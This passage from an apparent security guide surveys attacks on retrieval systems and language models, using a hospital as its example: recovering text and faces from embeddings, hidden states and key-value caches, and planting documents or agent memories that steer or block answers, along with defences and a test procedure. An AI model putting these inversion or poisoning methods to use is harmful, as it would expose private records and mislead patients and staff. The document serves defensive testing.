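score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Suppose a query has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a page has (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The best matches for the two query vectors are 0.9 and 0.8, so the page scores their sum, 1.7. Different parts of a question can match different parts of the page, which helps when the answer is in one cell of a large table. *AdaMerge* (2026) attributes the accuracy of these systems to the detail they keep for each patch.

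The same detail helps a thief. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, published in October 2026, the average page had 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers each, or about 397,000 numbers in total. That is roughly 260 times as many as text-embedding-3-small produces for a piece of text. The index also lists the vectors from left to right and top to bottom, so a thief knows which square of the page each one describes. The underlying models were trained to read text from images of millions of documents, so their vectors were likely to capture the words.

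The attacker in the study has only the stolen index, public documents and a set of public encoders:

1. The attacker encodes 2,000 public pages with each candidate encoder and picks the encoder whose vectors lie closest to the stolen ones. With 13 candidates, the index of a single page was enough to identify the right encoder in all 26,000 trials.
2. The attacker works out the shape of the page. On a page 31 patches wide, each vector tends to resemble the one 31 places later, which describes the patch directly below. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.
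3. The attacker trains an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors. It starts from random noise and turns it into a page in 50 steps, with the stolen vectors taking the place that a written prompt has in an ordinary image generator.

The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 pages from eight professional fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and read the rebuilt pages with text-recognition software. "Sensitive tokens" are numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. The last column gives the share of rebuilt pages for which a search using the rebuilt page ranked its source first among 19,252 pages. The last row is a control, with scores for the public training page most similar to the target.

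| What the attacker has | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Index pooled to a third of its vectors | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Index pooled to a ninth of its vectors | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Index in shuffled order | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled index, order restored | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Control: most similar public page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

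The attack scored 24 points higher than the control on words and 30 points higher on sensitive tokens, so most of the sensitive tokens it recovered came from the index. In one table, chosen as an illustration, it reproduced 59 of 60 numbers exactly. Without the vectors, the generator produced almost none of the right words.

The 98.4% figure means that the rebuilt page resembles its source closely enough to find it again, which is possible even when much of the text is illegible. Finding the source this way isn't an attack in itself, since someone who already has a document can encode it and look for the matching index. The definition of sensitive tokens is crude because it includes any ordinary word of three or more letters that starts a sentence.

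Pooling merges similar vectors to save space. Search kept 99.2% of its original quality with a third of the vectors and 97.8% with a ninth. Recovery fell below the control, which is encouraging, but the researchers didn't try to work out where the pooled vectors belonged on the page. An index pooled to a ninth still holds about 44,000 numbers per page, which a better attack might use.

Shuffling the vectors doesn't reduce search quality, because their order doesn't affect the sum of best matches, but it gives little protection. Each vector was computed using the whole page and retains traces of its position, so the researchers trained a model to put the vectors back in order. The rebuilt pages had about as many correct words as the control but more sensitive tokens, and 93.5% could again be traced to their source.

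Recovery depends heavily on the encoder. The same attack on a second encoder ranked the source page first 70.2% of the time but recovered only 7.9% of the words, below that encoder's control of 22.3%. The researchers ruled out the smaller training set as the cause but couldn't say which property of the encoder was. If the hospital indexes scanned letters this way, its tester should run the attack on the hospital's own encoder and report the control beside the result.

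### Faces rebuilt from templates

A face recognition system encodes a photo of each person it enrols as a vector, called a template, and stores it. When someone later asks for access, the system encodes a new photo and grants access if the new vector is similar enough to the template. A company may keep the templates and delete the photos, believing that a template reveals nothing about a face.

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) studies an attacker who rebuilds a face from a stolen template and submits the image to the recognition system to gain access. *LBFTI* (2026) studies an attacker who has a leaked template and can send photos to the encoder and collect their templates, but doesn't know how the encoder works. The attacker trains an image generator on these pairs of photos and templates, as vec2text trains its first model on pairs of texts and vectors.

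*SlerpFace* (2024) describes two other attacks. In one, the attacker submits a generated face and keeps adjusting it to raise the similarity score that the system returns. This needs exact scores but no stolen template. In the other, a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step, uses the stolen template as a guide to produce a realistic face with the same identity. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) notes that some older methods produced only low-resolution faces.

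A rebuilt face doesn't have to be a perfect likeness to pass a face recognition check, as long as its template is similar enough to the stored one. If a system accepts any similarity above 0.5 (an invented figure), a rebuilt face that scores 0.7 gets in even with a visibly wrong hairline. Partial recovery is therefore more useful for faces than for passwords, which must match exactly.

Whether a rebuilt face passes also depends on which photo the tester compares it with. The photo that produced the stolen template is the easiest to match, and a photo of the same person taken on another day is harder. A tester should report both pass rates at the system's real threshold, along with the rate for photos of strangers. A rebuilt image that passes in software may still fail at a door camera that checks for a live person.

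Attackers don't necessarily need suitable photos to train an inverter. Qin, Lei and colleagues (2025) train one on artificial samples in *Uncovering Risks of Data-Free Feature Vector Inversion Attacks Against Vector Databases*. Researchers also continue to publish new methods, such as *GMoE-FTI* (2026). People can't change their faces after a leak, so a stolen template remains a risk even if it resists today's methods. Templates therefore belong in a high risk tier even before considering EU law, which gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people.

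### What a language model computes as it reads

A language model produces three kinds of internal data that can leave the machine.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one token. In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers and sends the hidden states to another company's server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) considers a server that follows the agreed procedure but studies what it receives. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also considers outside auditors, who inspect hidden states for signs of false answers or attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Some systems also store the hidden states of documents for reuse.

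A key-value cache holds two vectors for each token at each attention layer, so that the model can write its next word without reprocessing the conversation. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that providers almost always store caches and move them between machines unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes would slow the service. Some services run the model inside protected hardware but still keep the cache outside it.

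A recurrent state is a fixed-size block of numbers that some newer models update with each token. It replaces part of the growing cache. The state leaves the machine when a service saves a conversation or moves it to another server.

In a RAG system, the prompt includes the retrieved passages, so all three also contain information from them. A cache from the hospital's assistant could therefore expose a patient's letter as well as the doctor's question.

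### Different prompts give different hidden states

The case for calling embeddings one-way rests partly on the fact that some functions inside a model give the same output for different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this doesn't make whole prompts collide. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For the standard type of language model that reads from left to right, they showed:

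s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ is the model's weights, and r is the final hidden state of the last token. The result holds with probability 1 when training starts from random weights and runs for any finite number of steps. The proof works as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Each operation in the model is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too.
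2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly either.
3. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because the researchers can construct weights that give the two prompts different states.
4. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. Training preserves this, because a training step can bend or stretch the space of weights but can't squeeze a region with volume into one without.

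The researchers also compared 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions.

The theorem assumes that the functions inside the model are smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that the numbers are exact. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Longer prompts also tended to make the most similar pairs harder to tell apart.

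Even if different inputs always produce different outputs, finding the input from its output may not be feasible. Nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, but the only known way to find an unknown text from its hash is to guess. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last hidden state alone. Their theorem weakens the argument that a vector must have lost the text, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker can recover.

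### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Recovering the text is much easier when the attacker has the hidden state of every token. The model reads from left to right, so the first state depends only on the first token. The attacker tries candidate tokens in their own copy of the model until one gives a matching state, then repeats this for each later token. For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most about a million tries, although there are about 10^144 possible texts of that length.

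Nikolaou and colleagues' version, SIPIT, uses the model's gradients (calculations of how each change would affect the match) to try the most likely tokens first. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also exactly recovered 10-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method to recover up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. A wrong token leaves an obvious mismatch with the stolen states, so attackers can spot failed reconstructions, as they can with vec2text.

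Dong and colleagues tested longer texts and larger models. Their method first searches for input vectors that would produce the stolen states, then picks the nearest real tokens. The table gives the results of their best attack at each layer of a 32-layer version of Llama 2, on instructions of up to 63 tokens.

| Layer the states came from | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88 |
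| 8 | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56 |

Sending states from a deeper layer reduces recovery but doesn't prevent it. Recovery drops partly because the search is harder, since the proof and the results on GPT-2 suggest that the deeper states still contain the information.

Length protected these texts much less than it protects text encoded as a single embedding. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 with a token F1 of 87. On the 25 longest prompts in the same collection, the best settings averaged 97. Vec2text, which works from a single embedding, scored 84 on passages of only 81 tokens. Each extra token gives the attacker another hidden state to use, while an embedding stays the same size.

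These attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker who can only send texts to the model and collect the states can train an inverter on those pairs. For Llama 3.1, this recovered 61% of instructions averaging 26 tokens, but only 13% of another set averaging 89 tokens and none of a third set averaging 177. Many private models are adapted from open ones, so Dong and colleagues also tried using the open original as a stand-in for an adapted model. Token F1 reached at most 43.

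How severe a leak looks depends on whether one counts recovered tokens or whole passages. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and attacked 32-token passages. The attacker recovered 94.2% of the tokens but only 13.7% of the passages in full. When two parties train a split model together, the server also sends back gradients, which describe how changing the states would reduce the model's errors. An attacker who also saw these gradients recovered 97.4% of the tokens and nearly three times as many whole passages (37.8%).

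The results also varied with the kind of text. A simpler attack recovered every token of a set of clinical notes, 65% of computer code and 63% of Wikipedia text. The notes came from regular templates, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on real medical records.

An attacker who has only one hidden state is in nearly the same position as someone with one embedding. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) estimates a single state of 2,048 numbers from physical measurements of the device running the model. Its inverter, trained on 2.68 million prompts and their states, is designed to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact words. So the number of states a system exposes matters more than whether they came from a language model or an encoder.

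### Recovering prompts from caches

Luo and colleagues attack caches in much the same way as SIPIT attacks hidden states. For each position, the attacker tries candidate tokens in a local copy of the model and keeps the one whose cache entry lies closest to the stolen entry:

t̂ = arg min over tokens t of |K_stolen − K(t | tokens recovered so far)|

The attacker tries the model's most likely tokens first, which shortens the search, and needs the cache from only one layer. In tests on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, an attacker with the right weights and some earlier measurements of the model's behavior reached a ROUGE-L of at least 97 on all five models and every layer tested.

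How much of a prompt the attack recovers depends on how closely the attacker's weights match the target model's. Using the open Llama 3.1 weights against an adapted version of that model gave a ROUGE-L of 87 from the first layer's cache, 12 from the middle layer's and 48 from the last layer's. Using LLaMA's weights against Llama 2, which was trained separately, recovered almost nothing. A private model adapted from an open one can therefore still expose its prompts, particularly through the first layer's cache.

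In another attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and reads the reply. ROUGE-L averaged 42, so the attack mostly recovers the gist, but it takes one request and no search.

Some attacks need no copy of the cache. Providers save computing time by reusing cache entries when two requests begin with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common serving software identifies entries by their tokens alone, so one customer's request can reuse entries created by another customer's. Reuse makes the reply start sooner, and *Where the Savings Go* (2026) describes how a customer can use this timing difference to learn whether someone else recently sent a particular text, which is a form of membership inference.

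Guessing an unknown text this way is usually impractical. Luo and colleagues point out that one popular system stores entries in blocks of 16 tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10^80 possible blocks. But much of a real prompt may be predictable. If a hospital tool always begins with the same instructions and a form in which only the diagnosis varies, an attacker with 20 likely diagnoses needs about 20 requests. Restricting reuse to a single user would prevent this, but *CachePrune* (2026) notes that it also gives up much of the saving. Restricting it to one customer account still lets colleagues on that account test guesses about each other's prompts.

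### Personal attributes in a recurrent state

A recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so an attacker can't match it to the text one token at a time, but it can still reveal facts about the writer. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the comments of 300 synthetic authors to Qwen3.5-2B, a model whose recurrent state has about 4.7 million numbers. They took a fixed random sample of 8,192 of those numbers (0.174%) and trained a simple predictor on some authors to estimate the ages of others.

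The estimates were wrong by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age in the training group. They were within five years of the true age for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median guess. The predictor was also more accurate than guessing for sex, relationship status and education.

The 0.174% figure makes the attack sound more efficient than it is, because a sample of 8,192 numbers is more than five times the size of a text-embedding-3-small vector. An embedding of the same comments might reveal age equally well, but the study didn't compare the two. The commenters and their comments were also synthetic, so the error for real people could be larger or smaller.

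The more distinctive risk is that the information persists. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues told the model one of four private conditions and trained a predictor to identify it from the state. After 24 more turns of conversation on public subjects, the predictor was still right for 42.2% of people, compared with 21.1% on matched conversations without the fact. Deleting a message from the visible history doesn't remove its effect on a saved state, so a service that honours deletion requests would have to discard the state or rebuild it from the remaining text.

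Fu and colleagues also estimated authors' ages without reading the model's internal state, using an ordinary account that could send requests and read the graphics processor's power use. For 60 authors, the average error was 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 for always guessing the median age. That gain is modest for the effort involved, and the attack is far less worrying than a copied state.

### How they compare with one embedding

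The recovery column gives the strongest result described so far for each representation. The studies used different texts and measures, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Representation | Numbers held | Where an outsider might get it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 768 or 1,536 per piece of text | Vector databases, backups, query logs | 92% of 32-token texts exactly |
| Page index | About 397,000 per page | The same places | 47% of words |
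| Face template | Often 512 per photo | Enrolment databases | A face with the same identity |
| Hidden states of one layer | 4,096 per token in Llama 3 8B | Split inference, auditors, saved activations | Short prompts exactly; long medical prompts at a token F1 of 97 |
| Key-value cache | Two vectors per token and layer | The host's memory and storage | Nearly complete prompts |
| Recurrent state | About 4.7 million per conversation in Qwen3.5-2B | Saved conversations | Age and other attributes, but no full text |

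Hidden states and caches reveal the most, but they usually exist for a shorter time. A thief who copies the hospital's vector database learns something about all 400,000 letters, while someone who intercepts hidden states gets only the prompts processed during the break-in. If the hospital runs its assistant on its own machines and clears the caches promptly, the internal states add little risk beyond that of the text already in memory. If a vendor receives the hidden states or saves the caches, the hospital should give them the same risk rating as the prompts.

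An assessor should therefore ask how long each representation exists, who can copy it, and whether anyone has switched on cache storage or saved activations for debugging. A tester can check whether customers share a cache without access to the vendor's internal systems. The tester sends a long, newly written prompt from one customer account, sends it again from another, and compares how soon the replies start. The test should be repeated enough times to average out ordinary changes in speed, with a new prompt each time because the first request may itself fill the cache. If the second reply consistently starts sooner than replies to equally long new prompts, the vendor is probably sharing its cache between customers.

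## Testing whether planted documents can steer retrieval

The tests described so far concern confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who shouldn't read it. Integrity is a separate property, which means that the data and the answers a system builds from it stay accurate because nobody can change them without permission. The hospital's index of public leaflets has no secrets to leak, but a false leaflet in it could give a patient the wrong dose.

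Integrity is also the main problem for the first section's premise that a vector database is inert. The database doesn't write answers, but attackers can change them through retrieval poisoning, which means planting documents for the search to find.

### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The text must rank among the top results for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition).

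The password example from the first section shows how the ranking works. The question "How do I reset my password?" had the vector (1, 2, 2). Suppose an outsider adds a page that sends staff to a fake helpdesk, and the encoder gives it the vector (2, 3, 6), which has length 7. Its cosine similarity with the question is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 = 0.95

| Page | Vector | Score | Rank |
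|---|---|---|---|
| Fake helpdesk | (2, 3, 6) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Genuine help page | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 2 |
| Canteen opening hours | (2, 2, −1) | 0.44 | 3 |

If the system passes only the top result to the language model, the model never receives the genuine page. If it passes the top two, the model receives both, and the attack succeeds only if the model follows the false one.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. A language model wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and a second part brought the text's embedding close to the question's. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker couldn't query the encoder, read the collection or use the system's language model. They chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections and planted five texts per question. For each question, the system retrieved five passages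 and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The size of the collection gave little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the few genuine texts closest to the question. Five texts among 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the collection. The attack also did about as well without access to the encoder as with full access. Keeping the encoder private is therefore a poor defence against planted text, though it can make stolen vectors harder to invert.

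Zou and colleagues also tested texts designed for other purposes, using Natural Questions. They planted five texts and retrieved five passages. The middle column shows how many of the retrieved passages were planted texts.

| Planted text | Places taken in the results | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned to rank highly | 99% | 1% |
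| Text tuned only to sway the language model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage with nothing added | 48% | 69% |
| The full attack | 96% | 97% |

The first three rows show that meeting one condition without the other achieves almost nothing. The attack in the fifth row matters more to a risk rater because it takes no technical skill. A short false passage on the right subject changed 69% of the answers here, 57% on MS MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch the passage, since it only states something untrue.

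The 97% success rate comes from conditions that favour the attacker. Planted texts could fill every place for retrieved passages in the prompt, and success fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. The scoring also counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success, even if the reply rejected it. When people judged the replies instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

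Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, re-ran the attack with one planted text per question and found a 48% success rate, using a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer. Qian also used a smaller collection and a different language model, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of texts alone. Qian's own attack, which needs access to an encoder and writes fluent text, reached 58% on Natural Questions and 55% on MS MARCO with a single planted document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. It is therefore still worth testing for an attacker who can add only one document.

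### Covering a whole subject

Attackers rarely know the exact words a user will type. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, studied an attacker who wants a message to appear whenever anyone asks about a subject, such as a public figure. Their attack, GASLITE, uses a sample of questions Q on that subject and tunes the planted passage p to maximise

(1/|Q| × Σ E(q)) · E(p)

Here E is the encoder, and the part in brackets is the average vector of the sample questions. Suppose the sample consists of the password question, (1, 2, 2), and a question about changing a login name, (2, 2, 1). Their average points in the direction (3, 4, 3). A passage with that vector scores 0.97 on both questions, while the genuine help page scores 0.89 on both, so one planted passage outranks the help page for both questions.

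One planted passage can match many questions on the same subject because their vectors are similar. Two unrelated questions might have vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A passage halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, and genuine documents could easily score higher.

Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages among 8.8 million, tuned them on half of the questions about a subject and tested them on the other half. On six of nine encoders, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, averaged over eight subjects. When the attacker knew the exact question, a single planted passage always ranked first on all nine encoders. When the questions could be on any subject, at least one of 100 planted passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions on most encoders.

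The attacker needs the encoder's weights, so GASLITE mainly threatens systems with open encoders. Encoders also varied widely in how vulnerable they were. With Contriever, the default encoder in the PoisonedRAG experiments, one planted passage reached the top ten for every question on a subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider Contriever unusually vulnerable, which makes it a poor guide to other encoders, although Zou and colleagues got similar results with ANCE.

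Ranking is only the first condition, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a complete system. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application, with ten passages disparaging Harry Potter hidden in the first book. They had tuned these passages on other people's search queries. OpenWebUI split the books into pieces by its own rules and passed the top three results to GPT-4o-mini. A planted passage reached the model for 65% of the 20 questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter. The same message planted without tuning reached the model for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

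If answers turned negative only when the model received a planted passage, it followed the passage in 35/65, or 54%, of those cases. A ranker or a different encoder would change the 65% retrieval rate, and a language model less likely to follow retrieved text would change the 54%. Both figures are rough because the test had only 20 questions.

### Documents that block an answer

A planted document can also stop a system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) introduces "blocker" documents. A single blocker can make a system refuse a particular question, even if the question is reworded. In one version, the attacker sends questions to the system and adjusts the document's text based on the replies. Documents made this way are easy to detect, and the paper leaves open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

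An attack that makes a system refuse to answer harms its availability, meaning people's ability to use it when they need it. The attack might go unnoticed for a long time because a refusal looks like ordinary caution. Safety tests that reward a model for declining to answer could even score the refusal as good behaviour. If the hospital's assistant stopped answering questions about one drug interaction, staff might assume that the records had nothing on it.

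### Poisoned agent memory

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Some agents save notes on earlier tasks as embeddings and search them when a similar task comes up. A false note must meet the same two conditions to steer the agent: it has to rank highly for the new task, and the agent has to act on it. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists one such attack, AgentPoison, which plants records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and uses a trigger phrase to get them retrieved.

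An agent's memory is more exposed than a document collection in one respect, because the agent writes to it. If the agent saves a summary of every email it reads, anyone who can email it can influence what it stores, and a false note may remain after someone deletes the email. The success rates in this section come mainly from systems that answer questions, so they don't measure how often a false memory would change what an agent does. A tester can measure that by adding a harmless false note to a copy of the memory and giving the agent a task where the note is relevant.

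### What splitting and re-ranking do to an attack

In many poisoning studies, the system searches whole documents and passes the top results straight to the language model. Real systems usually split documents into pieces and often add a ranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks under both arrangements. The table gives the range of success rates over three collections and six language models. The last row is an attack the team designed to survive both splitting and ranking.

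| Attack | Search only | With splitting and a ranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Adapted attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Splitting a planted text into pieces weakens the attack when the part that gets it retrieved and the part that carries the false answer end up in different pieces. For PoisonedRAG, the best 128-character piece typically kept only 32% of the whole text's similarity to the question. The ranker then ranks pieces higher if they answer the question by themselves, which fragments do badly.

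This is the best evidence that the headline rates overstate the danger to ordinary systems, but it is limited by the short pieces tested, which were between 128 and 512 characters. The smallest hold about 20 words, less than one PoisonedRAG text. A system that stores 200-token pieces would usually keep such a text whole, so splitting would protect it less, although the ranker might still rank the text lower.

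The adapted attack also removes most of the benefit by using passages that make sense by themselves wherever the software cuts them, tuned against a ranker as well as an encoder. The attacker doesn't need the victim's models or settings, only open models of the same general type. Smaller pieces did reduce the attack's success, from just over 90% at 512 characters to just over 80% at 128. But shorter pieces also make each vector easier to invert, so a developer who shortens them to resist planted documents may increase leakage.

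### Defences that change the search

Most defences in recent studies work either during the search or between the search and the language model. A simpler filter detects unnatural text by its perplexity, which measures how improbable the wording is according to a language model. It catches many tuned passages because they read like nonsense, but it misses fluent ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted GASLITE to produce more natural text, and the attack kept most of its success after filtering.

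Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, tested two defences that change the search:

- RAGPart cuts each document into five fragments and encodes them separately. It averages the vectors in every group of three, which gives ten versions of the document, and searches all ten. It keeps the documents that turn up most often, so a few tuned words in one fragment have less influence.
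- RAGMask hides a few words at a time and measures the similarity again. If hiding ten words cuts a document's score from 0.95 to 0.40, those words were probably there to attract the search, and RAGMask removes them before ranking the document again.

Without a defence, planted documents appeared in the results for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the attack, the encoder and the collection. RAGPart cut this to 15% or less, and RAGMask to 9% or less. Both defences made the search considerably worse, though Pathmanathan and colleagues say it remains useful. The table shows the share of Natural Questions searches that found at least one correct document when there was no attack.

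| Encoder | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

The RAGMask figures here come from hiding one word-piece at a time, while its protection figures come from hiding ten, so they aren't exactly comparable. The experiments also began with irrelevant documents that the attacker altered to make them rank highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that neither method can stop a false document that is already on the subject, such as one stating that the capital of France is Berlin. An encoder measures whether a text is relevant, not whether it is true. False documents of this kind changed 57% to 100% of answers in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

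*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for passages whose high score depends on a few words. It runs each question and passage through the encoder 20 times, each time dropping some words and internal connections at random. It then checks whether the score's gradient (how the score would respond to small changes in the encoder) stays steady across the runs, and ranks passages lower if it doesn't. Across the three collections, a language model judged that attacks succeeded on 76% to 91% of questions without the defence and on none with it. Attacks designed to evade ProGRank succeeded on 2% to 3% of questions.

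Systems defended by ProGRank can still answer incorrectly when the attacker's answer is blocked. Under attack, they answered 38% to 45% of questions correctly, compared with 1% to 17% without the defence. With no attack, ProGRank improved the answers on one collection and made them worse on the other two. Yin and colleagues tested it with only 50 genuine passages per question, far fewer than a real index holds, and it took nearly five seconds per question. It also targets tuned texts, so a plainly written false page might get past it.

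### Defences after the search

GuardRAG examines the retrieved passages as a group, on the theory that planted texts repeat one another. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters by similarity. For each cluster of three or more, it calculates

suspicion = relevance × ln(size + 1) / spread

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, and spread is the passages' average distance from that centre. A cluster of five passages with relevance 0.8 and spread 0.3 scores 0.8 × 1.79 / 0.3 = 4.8. Three passages with the same relevance and a spread of 0.6 score 1.8. GuardRAG would remove the first cluster and pass the rest to the language model.

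With five planted texts per question, this defense cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 77–87% to 2–8% on the open model Llama-2-13B and from 23–40% to 0–8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When half the retrieved passages could be genuine, GPT-4o without the defense gave the attacker's answer much less often than the 2023 models had when planted texts filled the prompt.

An attacker who knows about GuardRAG can make the planted texts less alike. When Jiao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who could see how the defence responded and choose the best five of 15 candidates, 23% of the attacks succeeded. One or two planted texts would usually escape the cluster rule, since it ignores clusters smaller than three. Qian's single-document attack is therefore a more serious test of GuardRAG than PoisonedRAG is.

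A defense can also mistake legitimate documents for planted ones because they agree. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 36% of the legitimate passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The hospital's records would often cause this error, because several letters about one patient repeat the same diagnosis.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method with the same weakness. It raises an alarm when the same words in several retrieved passages strongly influence the language model. With balanced settings, it caught about 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. On a small set of questions where at least three honest passages supported the same answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

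Combining defences helps but doesn't remove the risk. Qian used protections both during the search and while the model wrote its answer. The single-document attack still succeeded 26% of the time, and replies took six times as long. With the strongest combination, the attack success rate was still 21%.

All of these methods can still miss a well-written false document on the right subject, particularly if only one is planted. The language model can sometimes reject such a document using what it learned in training, but that training didn't cover the hospital's own procedures or patients. Checking documents before they enter the index and recording who supplied each one would address this problem more directly.

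### Cases outside the laboratory

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which put an AI-written summary above search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Journalists traced the advice to an old joke on Reddit. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite the Reddit thread as an example of the untrusted text that such systems read. Nobody planted the joke to mislead an AI system, but it still met both conditions, since the search found it and the model repeated it. Ben-Tov and Sharif also cite a 2023 post by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who reported that a hidden message on a web page could influence Bing's chatbot.

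Both cases involve live products, so they are useful evidence that the two conditions can hold outside an experiment. Neither includes a success rate or an attacker trying to cause harm.

The weaknesses in Deloitte's product and McKinsey's platform, described earlier, could also have let outsiders plant text. It would be hard to tell from the answers alone whether this had happened, because a false answer from a planted document looks like an ordinary mistake by the language model. An organisation that doesn't record which passages produced each answer may never find out.

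### Running the test

The tester should work on a copy of the index, so that no real user receives a false answer:

1. Choose 50 questions that users really ask and a harmless false answer for each, such as the wrong room number.
2. Write one plain false document for each question, and submit it by every route open to outsiders or ordinary staff, such as a support ticket or an emailed letter.
3. Ask each question in several wordings, using the live system's splitting, ranker and language model.
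4. Record whether the planted text reached the language model, and separately whether the answer adopted it.
5. Repeat with five documents per question, and run a control with none.

Suppose planted text reaches the model for 30 of the 50 questions and changes 15 answers. The planted text changed the answer in half the cases where it reached the model, so improving only the search would leave a language model that is often misled by the text it receives. A planted document that never gets into the index is also a useful result, because it shows that a check on incoming documents works. If the encoder is open and the collection accepts public content, the tester should add tuned passages, including some adapted to the system's defences.

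Someone who can write directly to the vector database could store any text with a copy of the target question's vector, which would meet the retrieval condition without any tuning. A ranker might still reject the text because it scores the words, not the vector. Testing this takes a few minutes with a database account that has write access.

### How harm depends on writers and uses

The same success rate can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The outcome depends on who can write to the index and on what happens to the answer. Four hypothetical systems at the hospital show the range:

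| System | Who can add text | What happens to the answer | What a planted document could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet search | Two web editors | Visitors open the leaflet themselves | Mislead visitors, if someone takes over an editor's account |
| IT support assistant | Anyone who sends a ticket | Staff follow the steps it gives | Send staff to a fake helpdesk |
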